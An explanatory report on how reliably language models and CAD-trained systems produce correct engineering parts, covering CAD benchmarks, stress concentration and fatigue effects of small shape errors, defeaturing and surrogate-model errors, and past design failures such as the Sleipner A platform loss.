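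GPT-6 Astra averaged an IoU of 0.931 on the DeepCAD parts and matched the reference's Euler characteristic in 95.4% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.891 and 91.9%. So about one part in 22 from GPT-6 Astra, and one in 12 from Claude Opus 5.5, had an error such as the wrong number of holes. If the check worked on nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's parts, about 360 of them were wrong with no visible sign of failure, compared with two for which the model produced nothing usable.

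The errors are also unevenly spread. GPT-6 Astra's median Chamfer distance was 0.17, while its mean was ten times higher, at 1.76. For a square plate one-tenth as thick as it is wide, random scatter alone gives about 0.19, so a median of 0.17 suggests the typical part was practically exact. A minority of parts that were far off raised the mean, and spot-checking a few parts could easily miss them.

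Shape scores normally leave out the parts for which a model produced nothing, which inflates the scores of unreliable models. If Claude Opus 5.5's 722 failures count as zero, its IoU drops from 0.89 to about 0.81. Wang and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which making DeepSeek-V3.2 write basic CAD commands instead of CadQuery raised its invalid results on simple shapes from 13% to 67% but also raised its average IoU from 0.54 to 0.71. They say the average rose because the parts that still produced valid shapes were mostly easy ones.

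Text2CAD, a model trained specifically for CAD, showed the opposite pattern. It failed to produce a solid for only 2% of the hardest shapes in that benchmark, but its average IoU on them was 0.04, so its solids barely overlapped the requested shapes.

### Missing features and wrong dimensions

Zheng and colleagues compared their own system, ReliCAD, with GPT-5.5 and four models trained for CAD. They drew their 1,000 test parts from a collection that includes fillets, chamfers and threads, and favoured complex industrial parts. In the examples they examined, the CAD-trained models tended to oversimplify the structure, omit critical features or put components in the wrong relation to each other.

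The scores are consistent with that description. CAD-Coder, one of the specialised models, produced valid solids for 91.6% of the parts, but their average IoU was 0.23. GPT-5.5 reached 0.86 and ReliCAD 0.88. ReliCAD uses GPT-5.5 but first writes a structured specification, then checks the finished CAD model against it item by item, using records from the CAD program as well as images. ReliCAD produced valid solids for 99.8% of the parts.

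Zheng and colleagues also ran ReliCAD using only images to check its models. The share of valid models fell to 92.3%, and some results that looked plausible still had missing features, wrong connections or inconsistent dimensions. This version made slightly fewer repairs per part (an average of 0.49 instead of 0.52), mainly because it failed to detect some errors. A low repair count is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

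*Text2CAD-Bench* reports a similar gap. An AI judge rated renderings of 100 realistic parts from 0 to 10, and GPT-5.2's valid parts averaged 8.2 for overall similarity to the intended shape but 3.7 for details. The judge worked from eight exterior views, so it could not reliably assess internal features or exact dimensions.

Editing an existing model is a separate test because the software must change one thing and preserve the rest. On 300 edits, ReliCAD's valid results averaged an IoU of 0.91. CAD-Editor, a specialised model, averaged 0.49. Zheng and colleagues report that CAD-Editor often made incomplete changes or lost existing features, but note that it was at a disadvantage because it had not learned to follow exact dimensions. ReliCAD's score fell to 0.63 on 100 edits from CAD-Editor's test set. Zheng and colleagues attribute this largely to vague instructions that allowed several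 valid results when the scoring accepted only one.

Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench*, measured how much the wording of the request matters, using 40 CadQuery tasks and five models. Their scoring has four levels:

- The code compiles and gives a valid solid.
- The geometry is close to the intended shape.
- The model still rebuilds correctly when its dimensions change, and its dimensions satisfy the stated constraints.
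- The design passes a physics check with a known formula, of the kind that gives 80 MPa for the narrow half of the example bar.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed all four levels on 22 of the 40 tasks. CADCoder, a specialised model, passed the first level on 39 tasks, but the third on only 2 and all four on 1. Its scripts nearly always made a solid, but an engineer could rarely resize it safely.

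The amount of detail in a request affects the pass rate much more than the choice between leading models does. In a comparison of prompt levels, the models passed 20 of 60 attempts with the most detailed prompts and 1 of 60 with the least detailed. This is consistent with models having to guess any dimensions the prompt leaves out.

### Parts that have to work

*CAD-bench* (2026), an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests whether parts fit together and move. Its 17 tasks range from a cube to a right-angle gearbox. The scoring software measures dimensions and position, analyses screw threads, and simulates the gearboxes physically to check whether they transmit motion.

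The researchers ran the tasks in April 2026 with language models on their own (19 runs) and with agents (32 runs), which can execute their code, look at the result and revise it. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.9% overall, and the best agent, based on a smaller version of GPT-5.4, scored 67.7%. The agents built a solid in most runs of every task, but their scores varied enormously:

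| Task | Agent runs that built a solid | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Flange | 97% | 91% |
| Large slotted plate | 100% | 85% |
| M3 socket-head screw | 88% | 51% |
| Spur gear | 84% | 35% |
| Gearbox | 84% | 32% |
| Threaded pair | 94% | 7% |
| Right-angle gearbox | 97% | 4% |

If parts were scored only on whether the agents produced a solid, the right-angle gearbox would score as high as the flange. The agents failed to produce even a plain box in 5 of 32 runs.

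Even these scores are more generous than an engineering acceptance check. When the researchers tested the scoring on deliberately faulty parts, a flange missing all four bolt holes scored 18%, and a threaded screw with no socket for the key scored 63%. A flange whose bolt circle was 1 mm too small scored 80%, although it might not fit the part it bolts to. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but a reviewer has to accept or reject the whole part.

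In *MUSE*, the final stage covers function, manufacture and assembly. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares drawings of each valid design with reference drawings and answers six yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.5 met 52% of these criteria over all 106 designs, with failed designs counting as zero. Among its 73 valid designs, it met about three-quarters. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% overall and GPT-4o 5%. (The paper's text puts the best closed-source models at about 19–21%, but according to its own results that is the average of all nine.)

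The MUSE scores are best treated as approximate. GPT-5.5 drafted the specifications on which it was later tested, though human experts reviewed them, and the judge model was also one of the models tested. On a sample of 20 designs, the judge's ratings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with a correlation of 0.71 on individual criteria. But it assessed robustness from a design's appearance, without calculating any stresses.

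Son and colleagues did calculate them. They collected 50 briefs from patents, datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies. One brief is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. It fixes the tube size and sets limits on the stress, the bending at the driver's helmet, and the risk of buckling in a rollover. Software meshed each submitted STEP file, ran the FEA program CalculiX and compared the results with every limit in the brief.

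Four models, each run at two settings, made 400 first attempts in total, and none passed every check. On average, they met 22% to 33% of the requirements for single parts and 6% to 15% for assemblies. After one round of feedback from finite element analysis, only one attempt in 400 passed every check, though the average share of requirements met rose by 13 percentage points.

More feedback helped considerably. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts per brief and received FEA results and 21 rendered views, including close-ups and X-ray images. It averaged 68 minutes per brief, met 60.5% of the requirements and passed 9 of the 50 briefs completely.

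One of the nine was a spacecraft panel that had looked plausible from the start. The first version had ample margins for stress, buckling and vibration, but it weighed about 70 kg per square metre, more than ten times the limit and as much as a solid aluminium plate 26 mm thick. In the version that passed, the agent kept the panel's outline but modelled it as equivalent to a lightweight sandwich panel, which cut the mass to 4.2 kg per square metre.

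Son and colleagues point out that someone looking at a rendered image would probably have missed this error. A reviewer who checked only strength would have missed it too, because all the strength margins were large. Son and colleagues judged the main repair invisible in five of the nine successful cases and only partly visible in the other four.

None of the 400 attempts passed, but some of the designs may have been physically sound. In three of the nine cases that eventually passed, the physics had been mostly right from the start, and the main fault was that data the checking software needed was missing or wrongly named. Conversely, a design that passes after ten rounds may still be unsound, because it has been adjusted to satisfy one particular analysis, including any mistakes in that analysis's loads or supports.

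### What the benchmarks cannot tell a reviewer

None of these benchmarks measures how often errors reach a released industrial part. In practice, an engineer edits the output, asks for changes, measures critical features and discards obvious failures. The rate that matters for safety is the share of designs that are still wrong after that work. It should be lower than the benchmark rates, but these studies don't show by how much.

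The tests are also easier than normal use in some ways and harder in others. Many benchmark descriptions state every dimension, which makes the task easier than a vague request from a colleague. But several tests give the model only one attempt and no tools. In *CAD-bench*, agents averaged 76% on hard single-part tasks, compared with 59% for models working alone.

The newest results cover only the easiest geometry. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on extruded shapes, while the tests with threads, gears and FEA used models from earlier in 2026. GPT-6 Astra may well do better on those tasks than GPT-5.5 did, but its success with extruded shapes is weak evidence that it will. The harder benchmarks are also small, and most of the *CAD-bench* results come from a single run per configuration.

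A company can estimate the rate for its own parts by recording every error that a thorough check finds after the engineer considers the model finished. If a check of 100 comparable parts finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 parts without an error.

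## What a small change of shape does to stress and fatigue life

The effect of a wrong dimension on strength depends heavily on its location, though most benchmarks count it as an error wherever it occurs. Stress rises where the shape of a part changes abruptly, such as at a hole, a notch or an inner corner, and fatigue cracks usually start there. Shrinking the example bar's two fillets from 4 mm to 1 mm removes only 64 mm³ of its roughly 100,000 mm³ of aluminium, but cuts its life under repeated loading to about a tenth.

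### How holes and corners raise the stress

The stress concentration factor, Kt, is the peak local stress divided by the nominal stress, the average over a stated cross-section. McGraw Hill's *Shigley's Mechanical Engineering Design Tutorial 3-13* notes that Kt depends on the shape of the part and the type of load, but not on the part's size. It doesn't depend on the material either, as long as the material stays elastic.

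For a small round hole in a wide plate under tension, Kt = 3. The peak occurs at the two sides of the hole, where its edge runs parallel to the pull, and it fades quickly. On a line straight across the plate through the centre of the hole, the stress is:

σ(x) = σ_nom × [1 + ½(R/x)² + 1½(R/x)⁴]

Here σ_nom is the nominal stress, R is the radius of the hole and x is the distance from its centre. The bracket equals 3 at the edge (x = R) and falls to 1.22 one radius further out. Most of the rise in stress around a 6 mm hole therefore lies within 3 mm of its edge.

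In 1913, the British engineer Charles Inglis published the equivalent result for an elliptical hole:

Kt = 1 + 2√(a/ρ)

In this formula, a is half the width of the hole, measured across the direction of pull, and ρ is the radius of curvature at the two ends of that width. For a round hole, a = ρ, so Kt is again 3. Squashing a 6 mm round hole to 3 mm along the direction of pull reduces ρ from 3 mm to 0.75 mm and raises Kt to 5. As ρ approaches zero, the calculated stress grows without limit.

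A fillet at a step has no such simple formula, so engineers use charts or equations fitted to them. MechaniCalc's *Stress Concentration Factors* gives coefficients from the handbook *Roark's Formulas for Stress and Strain* for this equation:

Kt = C₁ + C₂(2h/D) + C₃(2h/D)² + C₄(2h/D)³

D is the width of the wide half and h is the depth of the step on each side. The four coefficients depend on h/r, where r is the fillet radius. For the example bar, D = 60 mm, h = 10 mm and the nominal stress in the narrow half is 80 MPa. With 4 mm fillets, h/r is 2.5 and the coefficients are 2.505, −0.346, −1.502 and 0.342, so Kt is 2.24 and the peak stress is 179 MPa. The table gives the results for smaller fillets, with fatigue lives calculated from the power law explained below.

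| Fillet radius | Kt | Peak stress | Fatigue life relative to 4 mm fillets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 2.24 | 179 MPa | 100% |
| 3 mm | 2.45 | 196 MPa | 64% |
| 2 mm | 2.79 | 223 MPa | 33% |
| 1 mm | 3.52 | 281 MPa | 10% |
| 0.5 mm | 4.43 | 355 MPa | 3% |

Published values of Kt differ by several per cent. McGraw Hill gives Kt = 1.95, read from a chart, for a bar with the same ratio of widths and proportionally slightly larger fillets, while the equation gives 2.09 for that bar, 7% more. If the equation also overestimates Kt by 7% for the example bar, the peak stresses are about 167 MPa with 4 mm fillets and 262 MPa with 1 mm fillets. The ratio between these stresses, which determines the loss of fatigue life, stays the same.

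### Repeated loads and single loads

A metal part can crack under a repeated load that it would easily survive once. Over a limited range, test results for many metals roughly follow a power law:

N ∝ σ^(−m)

N is the number of load cycles to failure, σ is the size of the stress cycle at the critical point, and m is a constant fitted to tests of the material. If m is 5, for example, raising the stress 1.5-fold cuts the life by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. Replacing the bar's 4 mm fillets with 1 mm ones raises the peak stress 1.57-fold, which cuts the life by a factor of 9.6. A bar that would have lasted a million cycles would last about 104,000. Even going from 4 mm to 3 mm shortens the life by more than a third.

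The result depends heavily on m. Changing the fillets from 4 mm to 1 mm would divide the life by about 4 at m = 3 and by more than 90 at m = 10, so a real assessment needs test data for the actual alloy and surface finish.

Using the full Kt can also overstate the harm, because metals do not respond fully to a very small, sharp stress peak. Engineers often allow for this with a fatigue factor, Kf = 1 + q(Kt − 1), where q is the notch sensitivity, between 0 and 1. If q were 0.8 for both radii, fatigue life would fall eightfold instead of 9.6-fold. In practice, q tends to be lower for smaller radii, which would reduce the loss a little further.

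A single, steady load is less serious if the metal is ductile, meaning that it stretches before it breaks. If the bar's alloy starts to yield at 240 MPa, the stress at a 1 mm fillet never reaches the calculated 281 MPa. A small region at the corner stretches permanently, and the surrounding metal carries more of the load. According to McGraw Hill, engineers therefore seldom apply Kt to ductile parts under static loads.

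Engineering Library's *Bar Analysis*, taken from a US Air Force stress manual, uses an effective stress concentration factor of 1.0 for ductile bars in static tension, applied to the reduced cross-section. By that rule, the stress in the example bar is 80 MPa with or without its fillets. The manual's more cautious option is q = 0.2, which gives 100 MPa with 4 mm fillets and 120 MPa with 1 mm fillets, both well below 240 MPa.

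This relief does not apply to brittle materials, which break without yielding. According to McGraw Hill, the full stress concentration factor always applies to them, and designers must also consider stress concentration in most materials under fatigue and impact loading. A reviewer therefore needs to know the material and how the load varies over the part's life before deciding how much a lost fillet matters. An aluminium bracket that holds a steady weight might safely lose a fillet that the same bracket would need on a vibrating engine.

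### A missing hole and a missing fillet mislead in opposite ways

When a hole disappears from the model, so does the stress peak around it. Take the 6 mm bolt hole in the wide half of the example bar. CalcBee's *Stress Concentration Factor Calculator* gives a common formula for a central hole whose diameter is a fraction s of the bar's width:

Kt = 3 − 3.13s + 3.66s² − 1.53s³

Here s is 0.1, so Kt is 2.72. The nominal stress must be calculated on the section through the hole, where 54 mm of metal remains across the width. That gives a nominal stress of 59 MPa and a peak of 161 MPa. If the hole is missing from the model, the calculated stress there is 53 MPa. Refining the mesh would not reveal the error, because the analysis correctly solves a bar without a hole and converges to 53 MPa.

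A missing stress peak can also make the wrong place look critical. In a McGraw Hill example, a cast-iron bar with a fillet and a large hole has a peak stress of 36 MPa at the fillet and 81 MPa at the hole. If the model omitted the hole, the fillet would look like the critical point, and the highest calculated stress would be less than half the true value.

Removing a fillet has the opposite effect, because it leaves a perfectly sharp inner corner where the theoretical elastic stress is infinite. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *LiftGCN*, give the general form of the stress near such a corner as:

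σ ∝ r^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

Here r is the distance from the corner, and κ depends on the corner's angle and the loading. For a square inner corner in tension, κ is about 0.545. Each halving of the element size moves the calculation closer to the corner and raises the reported peak by about 37%, so after four halvings the peak is 3.5 times its original value. It will never meet a rule that requires it to change by no more than 5% with each halving.

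An analyst who refines the mesh will notice this, but someone who runs a single mesh gets one stress value, which may look reasonable. With coarse elements, it could fall below the 179 MPa of the correctly filleted bar. An experienced analyst might disregard the hot spot as a product of the sharp corner, but if the real part has a fillet there, the fillet's genuine stress peak still needs checking.

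### Estimating the error from a removed feature

Running the full model would show how much a removed feature matters, but would take the time that defeaturing was meant to save. Mathematicians have therefore developed ways to estimate the error from the simplified model alone.

One approach, feature sensitivity analysis, calculates how a result would begin to change if a tiny hole opened at a given point. For a round hole in a plate under tension, the percentage increase in stretch is three times the percentage of the plate's area that the hole takes up. The example bar's 6 mm hole takes up 0.47% of the wide half, so that half stretches 1.4% more and the whole bar about 0.6% more. The hole also triples the local stress, so an analyst can safely leave it out when calculating stretch but not when estimating fatigue life.

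The method assumes that the feature is infinitely small. Buffa and colleagues note that it deals with small internal or boundary holes but does not extend to more complicated features.

Energy-norm estimators drop the assumption of tiny features. The energy norm measures the strain energy in the difference between two solutions, added up over the whole part. To estimate the error from a missing hole, the software solves the simplified model, marks where the wall of the hole should be, and calculates the force per unit area that the solution transmits across it. The wall of a real, empty hole transmits no force, so whatever the calculation finds there is an error. In two dimensions, when the forces around the hole balance, the estimate is:

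estimate = √(|γ| × ∫d² ds)

|γ| is the length of the hole's edge, d is the unwanted force per unit area, and the integral runs around the edge. For a round hole of radius R in a uniform stress σ, this comes to √2 × πRσ. The true error is at most a constant times this estimate, and the constant does not depend on the size of the hole.

The formula also shows why this measure is a poor guide to fatigue. Halving the radius halves the estimate, but Kt stays at about 3 however small the hole becomes. The energy norm adds up the error over the whole part, so it can be tiny even when the stress at one point is wrong by a factor of three.

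Buffa and colleagues also covered features that add material, such as a fillet in an inner corner, although they worked with the type of equation that describes heat flow. Their method extends the solution for the simplified shape into the material that was left out, or into a simple box around it, and measures the mismatch there.

More recently, *A Certified Goal-Oriented A Posteriori Defeaturing Error Estimator for Elliptic PDEs* (Weder and Buffa, 2026) showed how to estimate the error in a particular result, such as the average stress on a surface or the deflection at the end of a beam. The software solves the simplified model twice, first with the real loads and then with an artificial load chosen to represent that result. For the deflection at the end of a beam, the artificial load is a force on that end.

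The software then multiplies the unwanted force at the missing hole's wall by the displacement from the second solution and adds up the product around the wall to get a correction to the original answer. Multiplying the energy-norm estimates for the two solutions gives a bound on the remaining error.

They tested the method on a beam clamped at one end and sagging under its own weight, with a hole that they moved along its length. The true deflection changed considerably with the hole's position, while the model without the hole always gave the same deflection. The corrected values followed the true ones closely. The error bound was about ten times larger than the actual error, so it was safe but could lead an analyst to keep holes that did not matter.

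The method is of limited use to a reviewer looking for a stress peak. The result of interest must not involve the removed feature or its edge, which rules out the peak stress at a deleted hole. The result must also be linear, so that doubling the solution doubles the result and adding two solutions adds their results. The maximum stress in a part does not meet this condition. The method covers holes and cut-outs but not missing material, so it cannot assess the example bar's fillets.

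If the missing feature is a small round hole far from any edge, the analyst can estimate the peak stress by hand. The analyst reads the two principal stresses (the largest and smallest direct stresses in the plane) where the hole should be, and calculates 3σ₁ − σ₂. In the wide half of the example bar, σ₁ is 53 MPa and σ₂ is zero, so the estimate is about 160 MPa, close to the 161 MPa from the formula. There is no equally simple calculation for a missing fillet, so the analyst should use a chart or put the fillet back.

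### Why surrogate models can understate the peak

Surrogate models can mispredict peak stress even when given the correct shape, because training usually minimises average error and the peak occupies very little of the part.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the stress at 10,000 points in the example bar and is exactly right except at 20 points by the fillets, where it gives 120 MPa instead of 179 MPa. Its average error is 0.12 MPa, and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 2.6 MPa. A second surrogate is 3 MPa too high everywhere, including at the fillets. Training to minimise either measure would favour the first surrogate, although the second is far better for judging whether the bar will crack.

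Training on displacements makes this worse because stress depends on how quickly the displacement changes from point to point. Under its 32 kN load, the example bar stretches by about 0.19 mm. A ripple of 0.001 mm in the predicted displacement, repeating every 4 mm, is about 0.5% of that stretch, but in aluminium it produces a false stress of up to 110 MPa. Cao and Song (2026) show mathematically in *The norm, not the labels* that an ordinary displacement error gives too little weight to the short, stiff patterns of deformation that contribute most to the stress error.

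Graph neural networks, a common type of surrogate, have an additional problem because they pass information between neighbouring points of a mesh. Zeng and Wang explain that repeated averaging over neighbours smooths out sharp variations. If each pass keeps 80% of a sharp pattern, about 17% remains after eight passes. Real networks also contain learned steps that can restore some of the detail.

This suggests that surrogates will tend to predict peaks that are too low. *Towards Structure-Aware Surrogate Modeling* (2026), which concerns contact stress in the knee, describes "peak-shaving" as common in deep surrogate models, so it measures the error at the maximum separately. However, many studies report only the size of the peak error, not whether the prediction was too high or too low.

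Cao and Song provide the clearest comparison of peak and average errors. They trained surrogates on 1,024 simulated blocks, each clamped at one end and containing up to three spherical cavities, and tested them on 256 others. The table shows average errors relative to a finite element solution on the same mesh. "Energy norm" means training minimised the strain energy of the error.

| Model and what it was trained on | Displacement error | Stress error over the whole part | Peak stress error |
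|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, displacement | 1.7% | 30% | 49% |
| Transformer, displacement | 4.7% | 37% | 78% |
| Transformer, energy norm | 2.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Smooth polynomial, no training | 0.8% | 4.5% | 22% |

The graph network predicted displacement best of the neural networks, but its peak stress was typically wrong by about half. One badly predicted block inflates the 78% for the transformer trained on displacement. The polynomial, a conventional approximation made of smooth functions, shows the same weakness without any machine learning. It had the lowest displacement error of the four but missed much of the peak stress.

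Changing only the error measure used in training made the transformer far better, which suggests that much of the problem is avoidable. The 3.9% figure should still be treated with some caution. The smallest cavities in the study could have a radius shorter than one element, so the reference solution probably did not capture the full peak around them. In some blocks, the peak may also lie at the clamped edge, where the theoretical stress is infinite and the reference value depends on the mesh. None of the networks worked well on much finer meshes.

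Zeng and Wang measured errors in models' stress predictions for the most highly stressed regions of a flat specimen pulled in two directions. For a basic graph network, the typical error was about 7% of the peak stress over the most stressed tenth of the points, and 11% over the most stressed hundredth. The model with the best score over the whole specimen was not the best in that hundredth. Zeng and Wang used the test data to decide which version of each model to keep, so the reported errors may be somewhat too low.

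*PI-GINOT* (2026) tested a surrogate on a shape closer to the example bar, a rubber-like "dog-bone" specimen with a narrow middle and curved transitions to wider ends. In eight cases, the displacement error was between 2.1% and 7.1% and the peak stress error between 0.9% and 13.3%. Errors in the individual components of stress reached 47.6%. The case with the largest displacement error had the smallest peak stress error, so neither error can be used to estimate the other.

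Even a modest error in peak stress matters for fatigue life. If a surrogate understated the example bar's peak stress by 13.3%, the life calculated from the power law with m = 5 would be about twice the true life. With an understatement of 49%, it would be about 29 times the true life.

Another possible remedy is to give highly stressed points more weight during training. *Element-Wise Femoral Stress Prediction* (2026) does this for the human thigh bone, reasoning that errors there matter most for predicting fractures. However, weighting does not add examples to the training data. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) tried a similar weighting for extreme temperatures and found no significant improvement on new cases. The training error fell, but the network may only have fitted its few extreme examples more closely.

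Cao and Song also describe a quick test for very bad predictions. The software calculates the potential energy of the predicted displacements:

Π = ½uᵀKu − Fᵀu

Here u is the list of predicted displacements, K is the stiffness matrix that a finite element program assembles before solving, and F is the list of loads. A positive result means the prediction is worse, in the energy norm, than assuming the part does not deform. The graph network's result was positive in 28 of 768 predictions, averaged over the load cases, even though its average displacement error was 1.7%. A prediction can pass this test and still have a badly wrong peak.

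No test of this kind can detect a feature that was missing from the training simulations. If a team removes fillets before running the simulations, the training data will not include a correctly calculated peak stress at a fillet. The surrogate may then reproduce the simulations accurately and still give the wrong stress for the part the workshop makes.

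## Recorded cases of hidden flaws in automated design

The best-documented cases of serious flaws hidden by automated design all involve conventional software. A brief news search on 4 December 2026 found no accident publicly traced to a generative design tool or a language model. The older cases are still relevant to reviewing AI-generated parts because in each one a program returned a wrong result that looked finished. For several, records show how the error got past the people responsible and what exposed it.

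### The loss of the Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform that Statoil, Norway's state oil company, was building for the North Sea. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, describe its base as a concrete structure 110 m high with 24 hollow cells. Four cells extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The outer walls were curved, but the walls between neighbouring cells were straight. Where the straight walls met, they left small triangular spaces called tricells, 32 in all.

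The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with water once the tops of the cells went under. A straight wall resists water pressure by bending, with a large shear force at each end. Shear is the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. The walls could not be much thicker, because the base had to float.

On 23 August 1991, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. Such a structure faces its most severe conditions at this stage, because it sits about 20 m deeper than it will in service. A tricell wall failed when the base was about 5 m short of the planned depth. Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, an industrial history, puts the inflow at almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute, far more than the pumps could handle. The base sank in about 18 minutes and imploded on the way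 down. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

The designers had analysed the whole base with NASTRAN, a widely used finite element program. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the findings of Statoil's inquiry, which considered 24 other possible causes. The model had 23,000 elements and understated the shear forces by 47% in the area that failed. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, puts the understatement at "some 45%".

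#### NAFEMS's equilibrium check

An engineer could have found the error with one line of arithmetic. In the simplified geometry that NAFEMS uses, the tricell wall spans 5 m between the solid joints at its ends. Take a strip of the wall 1 m high and apply a pressure of 1 newton per square metre. The total push is 5 N, and by symmetry each end carries half:

shear force at each end = pressure × span / 2 = 1 × 5 / 2 = 2.5 N

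This equilibrium check doesn't depend on a computer model, because the forces on a stationary wall must balance whatever its material or stiffness. The wall failed under the pressure at the bottom of a column of water about 65 m high, or roughly 640 kN per square metre. Each end of the wall was therefore carrying about 1,600 kN per metre of height. An analysis that found 53% of the correct value would have given about 850 kN, and no reasonable simplification of the geometry explains a gap that large.

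Hand estimates of the bending moment and the force along the wall are rougher because both depend on how much the joints give. Compared with a refined computer model, the hand estimate of the moment was about 14% too high, which is on the safe side, and the estimate of the force was about 10% too low. NAFEMS considers the hand results perfectly adequate for designing the wall.

A finite element program calculates forces at the nodes, which are the points where elements join, and stresses inside the elements. The nodal forces balance the applied load on any mesh, and even the coarsest mesh that NAFEMS tried gave a shear force of exactly 2.5 N. But the stresses balance the load only approximately, and the approximation can be very poor if the elements are large or distorted.

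NAFEMS then calculated the shear force from the stresses in a mesh of distorted elements similar to the one the Sleipner engineers used. The result was about 48% in error at the section where the program had evaluated the stress, and about 62% in error as an estimate of the shear at the end of the wall, where shear is greatest. These percentages illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct the original calculation, because NAFEMS used flat four-noded elements instead of the eight-noded blocks the Sleipner engineers used.

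Even with the finest mesh of regular elements, the calculated shear force still varied by 0.47 N, almost 20% of the true value, depending on which side of the joint the stresses came from. The stress at the sharp inner corner where the wall meets the joint is theoretically infinite, which makes the calculated stresses nearby inaccurate. The calculated forces also tended to rise toward the true value as the mesh got finer, so a coarse mesh tended to underestimate them, which is unsafe.

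The original mesh was coarse because the engineers modelled the entire base at once, and their computers could not handle many more elements. According to NAFEMS, engineers in this situation normally model regions of particular interest separately and in more detail.

#### The missing reinforcement

The understated shear led to a second weakness. Reinforced concrete walls often contain stirrups, steel bars that tie the two faces together and resist shear. According to Collins and colleagues, the tricell walls had 12 mm stirrups, but these stopped just below the place that failed. The joint between the walls was crossed by T-headed bars, 25 mm steel bars about 1 m long with a plate welded to each end. These were too short to help much in a wall without stirrups.

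Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, the structural engineering firm behind the design, hired two University of Toronto professors, Collins and Vecchio, to study the failure. They used software that models how concrete cracks. The table compares their result with the other relevant water heads.

| Water head on the tricell wall | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure predicted by the first Toronto analysis, after the accident |
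| 65 m | Estimated head at the actual failure |
| 70 m | Head the wall had to resist safely |
| 105 m | Strength required for a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure predicted by the design code's shear rules |

The Toronto team already knew roughly when the wall had failed, so the agreement between 62 m and 65 m is weaker evidence than a prediction made without that knowledge. But they reached it on the first run. Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which Industriminne says confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

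Further Toronto analyses showed that the wall could have resisted about 20 m more water, or 85 m in total, if the stirrups had continued upwards or the T-headed bars had been about half a metre longer. Either change would probably have saved the base that day, when the load was 70 m, but would still have left the wall short of the required strength of 105 m.

SINTEF's *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), from the Norwegian research institute that advised the inquiry, attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors: a serious inaccuracy in the finite element analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the reinforcement. Statoil added a third cause, that nobody had designed the tricell joint separately. The joint received the same shear reinforcement as the neighbouring walls.

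Collins and colleagues also blame the design code, whose rules overestimated how much compression strengthened the wall. Under the code, the wall's calculated strength was 120 m, above the required 105 m, so even if a better mesh had given the correct shear force, an engineer might still have passed the design. Statoil's team similarly found that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

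#### Why nobody noticed

The design software checked several thousand locations for several hundred load cases and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It underestimated the load on the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it left them off the list that guided the manual checks. A reviewer who inspects only the hot spots on a stress plot can miss a critical location in the same way if the model behind the plot omits a hole.

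The project's quality assurance procedures, which Collins and colleagues call "expensive and very formal", also failed to find the error. Statoil's inquiry noted that engineers relied on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results, and did the computer-based dimensioning without enough control over the separate steps.

The same error was already in the base of Shell's Draugen platform, which Norwegian Contractors was building. On the day of the sinking, the company's representatives told Shell that the Draugen tricells were probably too weak as well. Shell stopped work on the base and commissioned its own analyses, in-house and outside. After about three months, the results matched those of the full-scale trials, and construction resumed. Industriminne quotes Sigbjørn Egeland, Shell's construction manager for the base, as saying that it then became necessary "to test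 all the important conclusions with independent experts".

Statoil needed a replacement quickly because the lost production was worth perhaps $1 million a day, according to Collins and colleagues. Correcting the software would have taken too long, so the engineers returned to the hand methods used for the first such platforms about 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it had been built. The new base received its deck on 29 April 1993.

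SINTEF's lessons from the accident include more teaching of basic structural mechanics, more robust ways to calculate forces from stresses, and automatic warnings in commercial software about the risk of errors. The accident involved no AI, and the error was in the analysis of the shape, not in the CAD model. It is relevant here because the shape of the elements, which existed only in the analysis, determined how much steel went into the wall.

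### Walls that held up the slab beneath them

CROSS, the UK's confidential reporting scheme for structural safety, publishes anonymised accounts of errors that engineers send in. Report 886 concerns a large house where a blockwork wall stood on a concrete slab with no wall directly below. The slab should have been strong enough to carry the wall. But an engineer modelled the wall as a sheet of concrete in a 3D finite element program, then exported the slab to a 2D program to calculate its deflection and reinforcement.

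During the export, the software converted the wall into a line of equivalent stiffness along the slab. The line acted as a concrete beam as deep as the wall was high. Bending stiffness rises with the cube of depth so, for illustration, a wall 2.5 m high would be about 1,000 times as stiff as a strip of 250 mm slab of the same width and material. In the model, the wall largely held itself up, and the slab seemed to need very little steel.

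The builders followed the design and put in about half the reinforcement the slab needed. Excessive cracking in the wall revealed the shortfall shortly before the slab was due to receive another 75 mm of screed. Workers propped up the slab, and the permanent repair was a heavy steel beam under the wall, which required them to take down ceilings and divert services.

The 2D output showed no sign of a fault, because the program had correctly solved a slab with a very stiff beam on it. CROSS's expert panel thought a quick look at the stresses in the wall would have revealed the fault, since those stresses were unsuitable for masonry. The panel also found it disturbing that nobody in the office or on site had thought the reinforcement looked odd.

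Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, lists what was missing: a check of the modelling concept or the results, basic hand calculations, an independent review of the model, and a check of the final drawings by someone experienced. Livesey, CROSS's head of operations, says the designers modelled the walls as concrete to save time, whereas the original report calls this a mistake. Both could be true if someone took a shortcut without realising its effect. Neither account mentions AI.

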